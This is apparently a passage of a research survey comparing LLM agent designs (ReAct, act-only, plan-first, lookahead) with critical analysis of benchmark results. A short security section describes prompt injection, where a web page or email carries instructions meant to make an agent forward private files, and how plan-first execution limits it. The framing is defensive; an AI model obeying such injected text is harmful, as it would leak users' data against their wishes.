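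GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per condition, ten of each type, while the GPT-3.5 models played 134. For success rates p₁ and p₂ from n games each, the standard error of the difference is about √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]. For GPT-4 this comes to 8 points, so the 43-point gap between act-only and ReAct is more than five standard errors and is very unlikely to be chance. For Claude it comes to 9 points, and the 13-point gap is only one and a half standard errors. Claude's result is therefore weak evidence that thoughts helped. (The confidence intervals in the paper fit about 100 games in every cell. For 60 games, they should be almost 30% wider.)

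By the same estimate, moving the thoughts to the start clearly helped GPT-3.5-Turbo and probably helped the older GPT-4. The changes for the other three models are under two standard errors. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that performance improves when thoughts are not interleaved, but their figures better support the weaker claim that most of these agents lost little or nothing without the later thoughts.

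A placebo test is informative only if the real treatment works, and ReAct did worse than act-only with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Placebo thoughts did about as well as real ones in those models, but this shows only that neither kind helped. Only GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude did better with ReAct than without thoughts, and with both models the placebo agent scored below the act-only agent. Claude's score fell from 56.6% to 30.0%, a drop of about three standard errors. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge the drop, but it counts against their general conclusion that the content of the thoughts hardly matters.

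The failure condition doesn't test the content of the thoughts either. An illustration in the paper shows a thought beside the invalid action, but the full exemplar in the appendix has no thoughts. If the researchers used the exemplar as printed, this was an act-only agent that had seen two mistakes, and its high scores would belong with the act-only results. GPT-4 completed 60% to 70% of games in the two conditions without thoughts and 27% to 40% in the six with them, so writing any thought seems to have interfered with its play.

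One trajectory shows how a thought can do harm. The agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. With ReAct, it picked up the pencil, rejected the first shelf because it was empty, rejected the second because it held a mug, and never finished. When all the thoughts came at the start, it wrote one general thought and succeeded. A single example can't explain GPT-4's 43-point loss, part of which may come from formatting. ALFWorld accepts only commands in a fixed wording. GPT-4o scored zero in every condition because it wrote justifications before its commands, and the researchers chose not to write software to remove them. Claude also scored zero until they added an instruction to give only one action at a time, but the same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. The scores therefore partly measure how well each model's output suited the game's software.

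### Interleaved thought and interleaved feedback

"Interleaving" can refer to two things. Interleaved thought means that the agent writes thoughts between its actions. Interleaved feedback means that it receives an observation after each action, before choosing the next. Bhambri and colleagues removed interleaved thought and kept interleaved feedback in every condition. The difference is clearest in what an agent has in its context when it chooses a third action:

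| Agent | Context before the third action |
|---|---|
| ReAct | Task, thought, action, observation, thought, action, observation, thought |
| Thoughts first | Task, one long thought, action, observation, action, observation |
| Act-only | Task, action, observation, action, observation |
| Fixed plan (not tested) | Task, complete list of actions |

(ReAct agents in ALFWorld write thoughts only at some steps, so the first row shows the fullest case.)

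A thoughts-first agent that opens the fridge and finds no apple can try the dining table next. Its opening thought also depends on feedback, because the agent can't follow an instruction that begins "once I find an apple" unless it can tell when it has found one. The high thoughts-first scores are therefore not evidence that an agent can plan everything in advance and ignore what happens. They are also not evidence against "act to reason", the claim that observations improve later decisions.

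The results challenge the claim that an agent needs to restate its plan in words as it goes. In ALFWorld, the observations may make the next step clear enough, since an agent that has just picked up an apple can see that in the game's last reply. Bhambri and colleagues point out that their manipulation was possible only because nothing in ALFWorld changes except through the agent's actions. Where new information changes the goal or the available options, no one could write the later thoughts in advance.

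### How much depends on the exemplars

The strongest effect in the study came from changing the exemplars. In this table, all the agents wrote interleaved thoughts.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the same type (ReAct) | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| New goal location, pointless moves added | 30.0 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
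| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One of each of the six types | 32.0 | Too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One same type, one other type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Two of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

When both exemplars came from another type of game, every model's score fell to single digits, and the older GPT-4's fell to zero. Bhambri and colleagues call this a key result because the types share most of their actions and a person could easily transfer the method.

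Much of this collapse may have a less damning explanation. The prompt did not list the game's commands, so the agent could learn their wording only from the exemplars. Agents that had to heat something saw exemplars about moving an object, and agents that had to clean something saw exemplars about cooling, neither of which would normally contain the command the new task required. A person with the same two examples might also struggle to guess the exact wording. When at least one exemplar was of the right type, three of the four models in the table scored close to their usual level, while GPT-3.5-Instruct fell sharply.

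The synonym test has a worse problem, which is that the researchers seem to have replaced words automatically, even inside other words. Because "pen" became "ballpointpen", the printed exemplar contains the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" instead of "open refrigerator 1". Similarly, "potato" became "saucepanato". GPT-3.5-Turbo may have fallen to 1.6% because it copied a corrupted command, which would be some evidence of imitation but little evidence about the effect of synonyms. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude were barely affected.

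Two smaller tests are stronger evidence. Bhambri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Instruct exemplars about moving one object and asked it to move two. The agent had seen every command it needed and only had to repeat the procedure, but its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When they used heating exemplars for a task that only required moving an object, the rate fell from 18% to zero. Missing commands can't explain these failures, so at least this model depended on a close match between the exemplar and the task.

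But the thoughts-first agent showed this dependence too. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, its score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when it was given two exemplars of another type. The paper gives no act-only scores for the changed exemplars, so it doesn't show whether thoughts made agents more or less dependent on the exemplars.

Exemplars matter a great deal, but thoughts may matter too. In the original experiment, the ReAct and act-only agents had matching exemplars. The exemplars' similarity to the task may explain why both agents did fairly well, but it can't by itself explain why ReAct did better (71% against 45% with the best prompts). GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo did not reproduce that gap, which challenges it more directly.

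*GitOfThoughts* (2026) reports a similar dependence on close matches in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model was given one worked example before each of 200 hard problems. A near-duplicate or paraphrase of the problem raised accuracy by 12 to 13.5 percentage points from a baseline of 53%. An example from the same subject added nothing, so the model could reuse a solution but did not learn a method from a related one.

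### The WebShop results

Bhambri and colleagues' WebShop agents succeeded only about 1% to 8% of the time across six models and seven conditions, compared with 40% for ReAct in the original paper. GPT-3.5-Instruct stayed between 6.1% and 7.5% however the researchers changed its thoughts. They take this as further evidence that thoughts make little difference, but when agents fail more than 90% of the time for some other reason, a real benefit from thoughts could easily go undetected.

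GPT-4 attempted only 50 requests, completing four purchases without thoughts (8%) and two with ReAct (4%). GPT-4o, tested on 500 requests, also did about twice as well without thoughts (4.64% against 2.24%). A second table in the paper gives 8% and 4% for the same comparison, again with 500 requests. GPT-4o did better without thoughts in both tables, but the unexplained difference between the tables is as large as the effect. Llama-3.1-8B did better with ReAct (3.16% against 1.44%).

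Bhambri and colleagues suggest that scores collapsed because they drew requests at random, so the requests may no longer have resembled the exemplars. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Yao and colleagues' agent had only one exemplar, about deodorant, and few of its requests can have resembled that. *StateAct* (2024) reports average WebShop scores of 0.19 for act-only and 0.26 for ReAct across three open models, although it may have scored purchases differently. A fault in the set-up would explain the low scores at least as well as requests that didn't resemble the exemplars.

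### Later tests on other models

*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) most closely repeats the test of where thoughts should go. It compares agents that write no thoughts, one planning thought at the start, or a thought before every action. It also introduces a "reflection", in which the agent describes its current state in relation to its goal before acting. The prompts still contained one example. The table shows success rates on 134 ALFWorld tasks, in percent.

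| Model | No thoughts | One thought at the start | ReAct | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 30.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |

These results support half of the sceptics' case. In all four models, one thought at the start worked as well as, or slightly better than, a thought before every action. But ReAct also beat the act-only agent in all four, by 28 points (about five standard errors) with Llama-3.1-70B. GPT-4o scored 85.1% with ReAct, which confirms that its zero in the earlier study was not due to an inability to play the game.

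The reflection results are evidence that the content of the written thoughts matters. ReAct and reflection agents both wrote something before each action, but changing what they wrote doubled the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B. With that model, agents that only stated the current state or the goal did worse than ReAct, so a reminder was not enough. (In *StateAct*, agents that only restated their goal did better than ReAct, averaging 0.63 to its 0.58.) The size of the gain from reflection calls for some caution because Kim and colleagues were testing their own method.

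They also measured how thoughts changed the probabilities of the next action. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with ReAct. If they used natural logarithms, this is like going from 3.4 equally likely actions to 1.3. A thought with wrong information also concentrated the probabilities, but on the wrong actions. This may be why ReAct failed some tasks that the act-only agent completed, even with GPT-4o.

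Outside ALFWorld, later thoughts sometimes mattered more. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game about simple science experiments, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 27.5% of the time with ReAct, 14.7% with one opening thought and 14.2% with none. GPT-4o did about as well with a single opening thought as with ReAct. Kim and colleagues think that weaker models have trouble retaining and following an initial plan.

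The opening thought also seems to be the most useful for some trained agents. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter search agent that learned to choose between reasoning in words and reasoning only in its internal activations. It wrote most of its reasoning on the first turn, when it split up the question, and mostly searched without written reasoning on later turns.

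The objection about copying applies less to newer models, which can use tools without exemplars, but ReAct's format may still contribute little. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, compared ReAct with ordinary tool-calling in more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, 1.5% came from the choice between ReAct and ordinary tool-calling, and 41.4% came from differences in the models' measured reasoning ability. This is good evidence that developers gain little by imposing the ReAct format on such models. However, models can also reason during ordinary tool-calling, and GPT-OSS is trained to, so the study didn't test thoughts against no thoughts.

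The effect of more reasoning varies by model. Unlike Bhambri and colleagues, *Claw-Eval* (2026) measures repeated success, reporting pass^3 on 161 agent tasks. Raising the reasoning budget from low to high took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.3% to 55.9%, but GPT-5.4 only from 57.8% to 60.2%. However, Gemini also made twice as many tool calls with the high budget, so some of its gain may have come from extra observations.

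### Whether the text should count as reasoning

The Arizona State group makes a broader claim about reasoning models in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), which urges researchers to stop treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thinking. The group accepts that producing this text improves results, but denies that the text has to mean anything to a human reader or that its apparent meaning explains the improvement.

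Their main evidence comes from small models that they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps of a standard search algorithm, and the resulting path. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the group replaced the correct steps with steps from unrelated mazes. Models trained on the swapped steps found correct paths about as often as models trained on the correct steps, and sometimes more often. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed the two kinds, which suggests to Kambhampati and colleagues that the model needs a consistent pattern more than a meaningful one.

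They offer a tentative explanation in which the intermediate text is an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text PA that makes a correct solution more likely:

P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone)

Training would then teach the model to produce a suitable PA for each task, and the inequality does not require PA to be readable. This account differs from the claim about ReAct. If thoughts work as additions to the prompt, removing them should hurt performance, even though replacing them with other text might not. GPT-4's act-only result fits the idea that thoughts are useless or harmful, but it does not support the idea that they help for a non-obvious reason.

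When discussing agents, Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly limit their doubts to the written thoughts and don't question the value of tool calls or their results. A tool call has to be usable by the tool that receives it, and it may have consequences that the agent can't reverse. They therefore separate thoughts from tool calls and tool results, and criticize Ríos-García and colleagues for describing all three as reasoning traces.

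Several replies accept part of the argument. *State over Tokens* (2025) agrees that the text does not faithfully explain the model's computation, but argues that it plays an important part in producing the answer. One possible explanation for placebo effects is that any extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) addresses this explanation, reporting evidence that the content of the reasoning matters, not its length. It also warns that earlier experiments on length may also have changed the content.

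Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes a blunter reply from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who blames a well-known set of negative results from Apple on a training quirk in now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. He was not responding to the ReAct experiments, but the same concern about old models applies to those experiments. The researchers interviewed for the article all acknowledged that findings from smaller open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. Kambhampati compares the intermediate text to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where related words may help but the exact ones hardly matter.

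Experiments that replace an agent's reasoning have produced conflicting results. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes tests on DeepThinkVLA, a robot-control model trained to reason before it moves. The researchers reversed statements in its reasoning, for instance changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding". Success rates were between 87% and 91% with substituted reasoning and 86% with the original. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish changed the gripper commands in 22% of cases, so the robot's movements depended on the text even though its success did not. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), by contrast, reports that a navigation model's performance collapsed when researchers substituted plausible but wrong reasoning. That model's reasoning usually ended by naming a direction, so it already more or less contained the decision.

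*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a more direct test of content. Researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the agent gave the action that matched the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much of the reasoning they transplanted, and gave the action that matched its actual prompt only 13% to 17%. A placebo could not have this effect, since it points to no particular action. The agent was following the content of the text, which led it away from the action it would otherwise have taken.

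## The view that agents should plan first and replan only when needed

A plan-first agent writes all its tool calls before making any of them. Ordinary software then runs the calls, and the model writes a new plan only if something goes wrong. Advocates say this costs less than interleaving and works just as well on many tasks. Another argument is that an agent choosing one step at a time is bound to be short-sighted. That is a reason for the agent to look ahead, which it can do without committing to a plan.

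### Plans with gaps for the results

An agent that plans first can't know what its searches will return, so its plan has to refer to the results indirectly. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), short for "reasoning without observation", does this with placeholders. It divides the agent into three parts. The planner lists the steps and gives each future result a name, such as #E1, that later steps can use as input. The workers call the tools and fill in the results. The solver reads the plan and the results, then writes the answer. The main model therefore runs only twice, however many tools the plan uses.

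Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, added parallel execution and replanning in a system called LLMCompiler. One of their examples asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. In simplified form, the plan is:

| Task | Tool call | When it can start |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | search(Microsoft market cap) | Immediately |
| $2 | search(Apple market cap) | Immediately |
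| $3 | calculate($2 / $1) | When $1 and $2 have finished |

A simple program starts both searches at once, puts their results into the third task and runs it. A ReAct agent would search for one company and read the result before searching for the other.

If the results make the rest of the plan useless, LLMCompiler sends those results back to the planner, which writes a new set of tasks. Kim and colleagues tested this on the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24 (2, 4, 4 and 7 give 4 × (7 − 4) × 2). Their search method generates partial solutions, keeps the promising ones and builds on those. LLMCompiler planned one round at a time because each round depends on which partial solutions the previous one kept.

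### The first results

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public sets of questions, using GPT-3.5 and the same tools for both.

| Questions | ReAct, accuracy (%) | ReWOO, accuracy (%) | ReAct, tokens per question | ReWOO, tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
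| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions) | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| PhysicsQuestions | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |

ReWOO scored higher than ReAct on all six benchmarks, by an average of 2.6 points. (The paper reports an absolute gain of 4.4%, which seems to be a mislabeled relative gain.) Only the TriviaQA gap is clearly larger than chance, and GPT-3.5 scored 80.6% there without tools, so both agents lowered its score. The token savings are more convincing, though HotpotQA accounts for much of the total. The HotpotQA prompt held six worked examples, which ReAct processed again at every step. Unlike ReWOO's, ReAct's examples also included long search results.

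Xu and colleagues were surprised that planning without seeing tool results could be more accurate, so they labelled 100 failures of each method. Bad reasoning contributed to 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. Another 18 of ReAct's failures came from running out of context, which never happened with ReWOO. A typical ReAct agent tried one tool, tried a second when the first failed, then went back to the first, and kept alternating until it reached the limit. Unhelpful tool results were a bigger problem for ReWOO (29 failures, against 20 for ReAct). For instance, its plan might include a step to extract a person's age from their Wikipedia entry when the entry didn't give it.

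In a test where every tool was set to return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. The ReWOO paper describes ReWOO as more robust for this reason. But ReWOO's remaining correct answers must have come from the model's memory, since the tools supplied nothing. A user who wanted sourced answers might prefer an agent that reported finding no evidence.

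LLMCompiler's main advantage was speed. With GPT-3.5, it answered HotpotQA comparison questions 1.8 times as fast as ReAct and cost about 70% less, with nearly the same accuracy (62.0% against 62.5%). On a film recommendation task with eight independent searches, it was 3.7 times as fast and scored 77.1% to ReAct's 72.5%. An agent doesn't need a complete plan to get most of this benefit. OpenAI's parallel function calling, then newly released, lets a model request several independent tools in one reply and then read all the results. On the film task, this was 2.8 times as fast as ReAct and scored 77.0%. A full plan saves further model calls only when some tool calls depend on others.

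LLMCompiler also did well at online shopping, which seems poorly suited to advance planning. On 500 WebShop requests with GPT-4, it succeeded 55.6% of the time, compared with 35.2% for ReAct. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to LLMCompiler opening all ten products that a search returned, while ReAct tended to buy after seeing too few. LLMCompiler's tools included a function that did this, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of looking at ten products than about when an agent should plan.

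### The cost argument

An interleaved agent rereads its whole context before every action. If the initial prompt has C tokens, each step adds s tokens and the agent makes k calls, the total input is

kC + s·k(k − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of k. A plan-first agent reads the prompt once to plan and once more, with all the results, to answer:

2C + ks.

With a 2,000-token prompt, 500 tokens per step and ten steps, the interleaved agent reads 2,000 tokens on its first call, 2,500 on its second and 6,500 on its tenth, or 42,500 in total. The plan-first agent reads 2,000 and then 7,000, or 9,000 in total. With twenty steps the totals are 135,000 and 14,000, so the ratio of interleaved to plan-first tokens rises from 4.7 to 9.6.

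Caching greatly reduces the plan-first agent's cost advantage. A provider can store its processing of the start of a context and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. Suppose that cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price. Of the interleaved agent's 42,500 tokens, only 6,500 are new (the last call's context) and 36,000 are repeats, so the agent costs as much as 6,500 + 3,600 = 10,100 full-price tokens. The plan-first agent costs as much as 9,000 at most, or 7,200 if its second call can reuse the cached prompt. The cost ratio therefore falls from nearly five to one to between 1.1 and 1.4 to one.

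Caching doesn't reduce waiting time in the same way, because the interleaved agent still has to make ten calls in sequence. It also doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens, which are usually more expensive than input tokens. Replanning reduces the plan-first agent's advantage, because each new plan requires another call with a longer context.

### A controlled comparison from 2026

The 2023 systems differed from ReAct in their prompts and error handling as well as in when they planned. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the planning horizon, the number of steps an agent plans before it acts. They prompted the model to generate either the entire plan or one action at a time, and kept the tools, the ten worked examples and the retry limits the same.

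In their notation, q is the question, aₜ is a tool call and oₜ is its result. The step-by-step agent draws each call aₜ from π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁). The plan-first agent draws its whole plan from π(q). If the call at step k fails, it draws a new plan from π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), using the same kind of information a step-by-step agent would have at that point. The researchers argue that earlier studies made planning first look brittle because the planners in those studies could not replan.

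The agents answered questions that required them to combine facts from a source:

- **Knowledge bases.** KQA Pro supplied 929 questions about a part of Wikidata, with 27 tools for operations such as finding an entity or following a relation. GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ supplied another 1,115 about a larger database, with seven tools.
- **Wikipedia.** The researchers combined up to five HotpotQA questions into one, making 1,000 test items. The agent had one tool for searching and another for reasoning about the results.

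The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs, with planning first before the slash and step by step after it.

| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 80.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 84.8 | 90.1 / 91.2 | 90.8 / 87.0 |
| GrailQA | 72.5 / 72.6 | 72.2 / 74.0 | 80.4 / 78.2 | 84.5 / 69.1 |
| WebQSP | 75.1 / 72.9 | 78.0 / 78.4 | 77.1 / 75.9 | 81.5 / 79.9 |
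| GraphQ | 53.5 / 54.0 | 62.0 / 59.4 | 70.4 / 70.2 | 74.9 / 57.7 |
| Combined HotpotQA | 57.2 / 60.4 | 51.7 / 61.5 | 60.5 / 59.3 | 54.5 / 51.9 |

In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the two methods scored within four points of each other. Gemini did much better when planning first on GrailQA and GraphQ, and Qwen3 did much better when working step by step on HotpotQA.

Acting step by step typically used two to three times as many input tokens as planning first. The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 and was highest on KQA Pro, where the descriptions of 27 tools made the prompt long. Caching lowers the price of these input tokens. Planning first reduced output tokens only for GPT-5-mini, because that model otherwise generated long reasoning before every call, and increased them for the other three models. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini used 22,017 input tokens and 1,099 output tokens when planning first, compared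 with 31,737 and 223 when acting step by step. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, planning first saves 19% here without caching.

#### Depth, breadth and tool failure

Averages could hide an advantage for step-by-step agents on complicated questions, so Otani and colleagues measured the structure of each question. Depth, d, is the length of the longest chain of tool calls in which each call depends on the previous result. Breadth, b, is the total number of calls divided by d. For example, to find out whether Instagram's parent company has more employees than Google, an agent looks up Google, looks up Instagram, finds Instagram's parent and compares the two companies. These four calls have a depth of 3 and a breadth of 4/3.

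They then fitted a model of the chance of success, with x = 1 for step-by-step agents and x = 0 for plan-first agents:

logit P(success) = β₀ + β₁d + β₂b + β₃x + β₄(d·x) + β₅(b·x) + controls.

If reading every result helped more in long chains, β₄ would be positive. Across 12 combinations of model and question type, it differed significantly from zero only twice, both times negatively. The breadth term, β₅, was significant five times, and only one of those values was positive. Deeper and broader questions were harder for both kinds of agent, to about the same degree.

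To test tool failure, the researchers stopped the knowledge-base tools from correcting inexact names and limited the search tool to one document instead of ten. Most scores fell by similar amounts for both methods. The main exception was Gemini, which lost 19.0 points on HotpotQA when working step by step and 6.5 when planning first. GPT-5-mini lost 6.7 points when planning first and none when working step by step. The change barely affected any model's score on KQA Pro, so that part of the test provides little evidence about tool failure.

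Gemini's losses seem to come from repeating the same call. With the stricter search tool, it repeated an identical call at least once on 66.9% of HotpotQA items when working step by step, compared with 13.9% when planning first. In one case, it searched for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, got an error, and repeated the query. When planning first, it reworded the query and moved on to another part of the question. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing a complete route to the answer makes the model more likely to change its approach, whereas it tends to repeat its last action when choosing only the next one.

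A simpler cause may be that the step-by-step agent couldn't see its earlier thoughts. In the study's formula, the agent's history contains its actions and their results, but not its earlier thoughts. The experiments also avoided the models' native tool-calling interfaces, which developers normally use to return those thoughts. A model that must restart its reasoning after each error is more likely to reach the same idea twice. If that happened here, the study understates what interleaved thinking can do when the model retains its reasoning.

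The choice of questions also favoured planning first. Otani and colleagues removed HotpotQA questions in which one step might return several candidates to check individually, so an agent could usually outline a solution from the question's wording. The ten worked examples came from similar questions, which gave the planner patterns to copy. They limit their conclusion to "well-defined data-centric tasks" and accept that step-by-step planning may be better for exploration.

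### The argument that step-by-step agents are short-sighted

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that agents such as ReAct fail on long tasks because they judge each action by how good it looks now. They describe the agent as being in a state s with a set of available actions A(s). Taking action a leads to a new state T(s, a), and a function r̂ scores the move. A step-wise greedy policy always picks the action with the highest immediate score:

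π(s) = argmax over a in A(s) of r̂(s, a, T(s, a)).

Suppose an agent has to get a traveller to an island tonight. Train A is faster and cheaper than Train B, but the last ferry from its port has already left. Train B's port still has a ferry. The agent scores the trains by speed and price. Reaching the island is worth 10, and a train journey is worth nothing by itself.

| First action | Score now | Reward now | Reward from the next step | Total reward |
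|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Train B | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The greedy agent takes train A and gets nothing. An agent that simulates one further step compares the totals and takes train B.

Wang and colleagues use this structure to prove three propositions. In them, û(s, a) is any score for an action in a state, whether or not it reflects later rewards.

1. If û prefers one action to another in some state, then for any number M there is an environment in which the greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns at least M. (Replace the 10 in the table with M.)
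2. Beam search, which keeps the B best-scoring partial plans instead of one, doesn't solve the problem. If B + 1 dead ends all score higher than the right first action, the search discards the right one immediately.
3. In some environments, every policy that relies only on such scores earns 0, while a policy that looks one step further ahead earns the maximum.

These are worst-case results, and a similar worst case exists for agents that look ahead. If an agent looks k steps ahead on a task of H steps, and the largest single reward is R, there are environments in which it falls short of the best policy by at least R·⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋. On a 21-step task, that is 10R for k = 1 and 4R for k = 4. The third proposition also assumes that the agent with lookahead has the true function T, so it can find out for certain where each action leads. An agent working with someone's inbox or bank account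 has no such simulator and would have to guess.

#### The experiments

To test whether real models behave this way, Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions by following links through a database from a starting entity to the answer. They made sure a path existed and varied only how the agent chose its next link. As paths got longer, accuracy fell sharply when the agent chose by immediate score and more slowly when it looked ahead.

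They also marked certain first moves as traps, which had high immediate scores but cut off the answer or made the path much longer. The greedy agent chose a trap 55.6% of the time, beam search 71.9%, and an agent with shallow lookahead 23.6%. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a trap had to score well on the same measure that the greedy agent maximized. A test in which the researchers chose the first move is more informative. When they forced a correct one, all the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. The greedy agent reached the answer after its first error only 5.4% of the time. (Whether errors accumulate in other kinds of task is a separate question.)

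Their remedy, FLARE, works as follows:

1. The model proposes up to eight possible next actions.
2. The agent simulates 16 possible futures, each up to three steps long, and spends more of them on branches that have gone well so far.
3. A language model scores each future as a whole by comparing it with others.
4. The agent credits each score to the actions that led to it, and takes the first action with the best average.
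5. It then discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the new state.

On the three sets of database questions, FLARE raised average accuracy by 11 to 12 points over the greedy agent. With FLARE, the small model Llama-3.1-8B beat a greedy GPT-4o agent in five of six comparisons and lost the other by 0.1 points.

Because of step 5, FLARE replans after every action, which makes it the opposite of a plan-first agent. Wang and colleagues explain that the scores are unreliable and that committing to a whole sequence would carry an early mistake through to the end. Their argument therefore supports more thinking at each step and counts against fixed plans as much as against greedy choices.

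They also tested several methods on 200 ALFWorld household tasks. ReAct succeeded on 61.3%, ReAct with a tree search that committed to its full plan on 73.5%, and FLARE on 77.8%. The gap between the last two is about one standard error, so these results are much stronger evidence for looking ahead than for replanning at every step.

### Thoughts that simulate later steps

It isn't clear that a ReAct agent is greedy in this sense. In the lettuce example that Yao and colleagues wrote for ALFWorld, the first thought lists finding, taking, cleaning and placing the lettuce. In the island example, an agent could write "the last ferry from that port has left, so train A is no use" before choosing, which would make it less likely to book train A. The agent would still pick the action that looked best at that moment, but it would consider the consequences when judging which was best.

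The mathematics doesn't rule this out, because the propositions apply only to a score that fails to track later rewards in the environment at hand. Any rule for choosing actions can be described as maximizing some score. Even a perfect rule can, if the score is the total reward an action will eventually bring. Only experiments can show whether a model's judgements fail to track later rewards, and most of those in the paper used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which were not trained to reason at length before acting.

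The one trained reasoner in the ALFWorld comparison, a policy that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did as well as FLARE, succeeding on 77.4% of tasks. Wang and colleagues credit it with partial lookahead. Similarly, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, calls ReAct myopic and prone to loops, but describes OpenAI's o1 and o3 as searching internally. "Greedy" therefore describes a prompted agent with short thoughts better than it describes a current reasoning model. A simulation in words can still be wrong. The model's information about the ferry comes from its weights or an earlier observation, and nothing checks it until the traveller arrives at the port.

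### Security

Web pages and emails can contain text written to manipulate an agent that reads them, such as an instruction to forward private files. This is called prompt injection. An interleaved agent reads such text before it chooses its next action, so the text can influence every later choice. If an agent fixes its plan before reading anything from outside, the text can influence less of what it does. Suppose the plan is to open a report, summarize it and email the summary to Anna. A malicious sentence in the report could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't add a second recipient or a new tool call.

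The protection depends on how strictly the software follows the plan. If Anna's address came from a document the agent looked up, an attacker could change it in that document. Replanning after reading the malicious text could also let that text affect the new plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building secure plan-first agents, describes executors that range from a simple loop over the steps to a complete ReAct agent for each step. Using a ReAct agent for a step brings back much of the exposure within that step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that giving a plan to an ordinary ReAct agent doesn't force the agent to follow it.

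### What a plan cannot specify

The main objection to planning first is that an agent can't plan around facts it has yet to discover. Xu and colleagues concede this with an ALFWorld game in which the agent has to put a vase in a safe. The room contains the safe and 26 other places to look, such as shelves and drawers. The planner doesn't know which of them holds a vase, so it would have to plan a visit to every one. If a single vase is equally likely to be in any of the 26, an agent that stops when it finds the vase makes 13.5 visits on average. A plan with a loop ("check each place until you find a vase") would solve this problem, but only because the planner knows in advance what kind of information it is missing.

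Replanning on failure also misses mistakes that don't look like failures. A search can return a plausible fact about the wrong person, and the next step will use it. Otani and colleagues' tools made this less likely because they returned an error when they found no valid result. *VReAct* (2026), a small pilot study, describes an item on which every intermediate answer passed its checks and the only error was in how they were combined. Agents failed that item with and without a plan. Across all items, one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 runs that did not carry out a plan. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason not to assume that every system will show the parity Otani and colleagues found.

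*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) proves that an agent planning as it acts can, in principle, match or exceed the success rate of the same model planning in advance. It could write a full plan in its first thought and depart from it only when an observation gave it a reason to. Real agents may fall short of this because they get stuck in loops or are distracted by a long history, and plan-first agents have gained accuracy in these cases.

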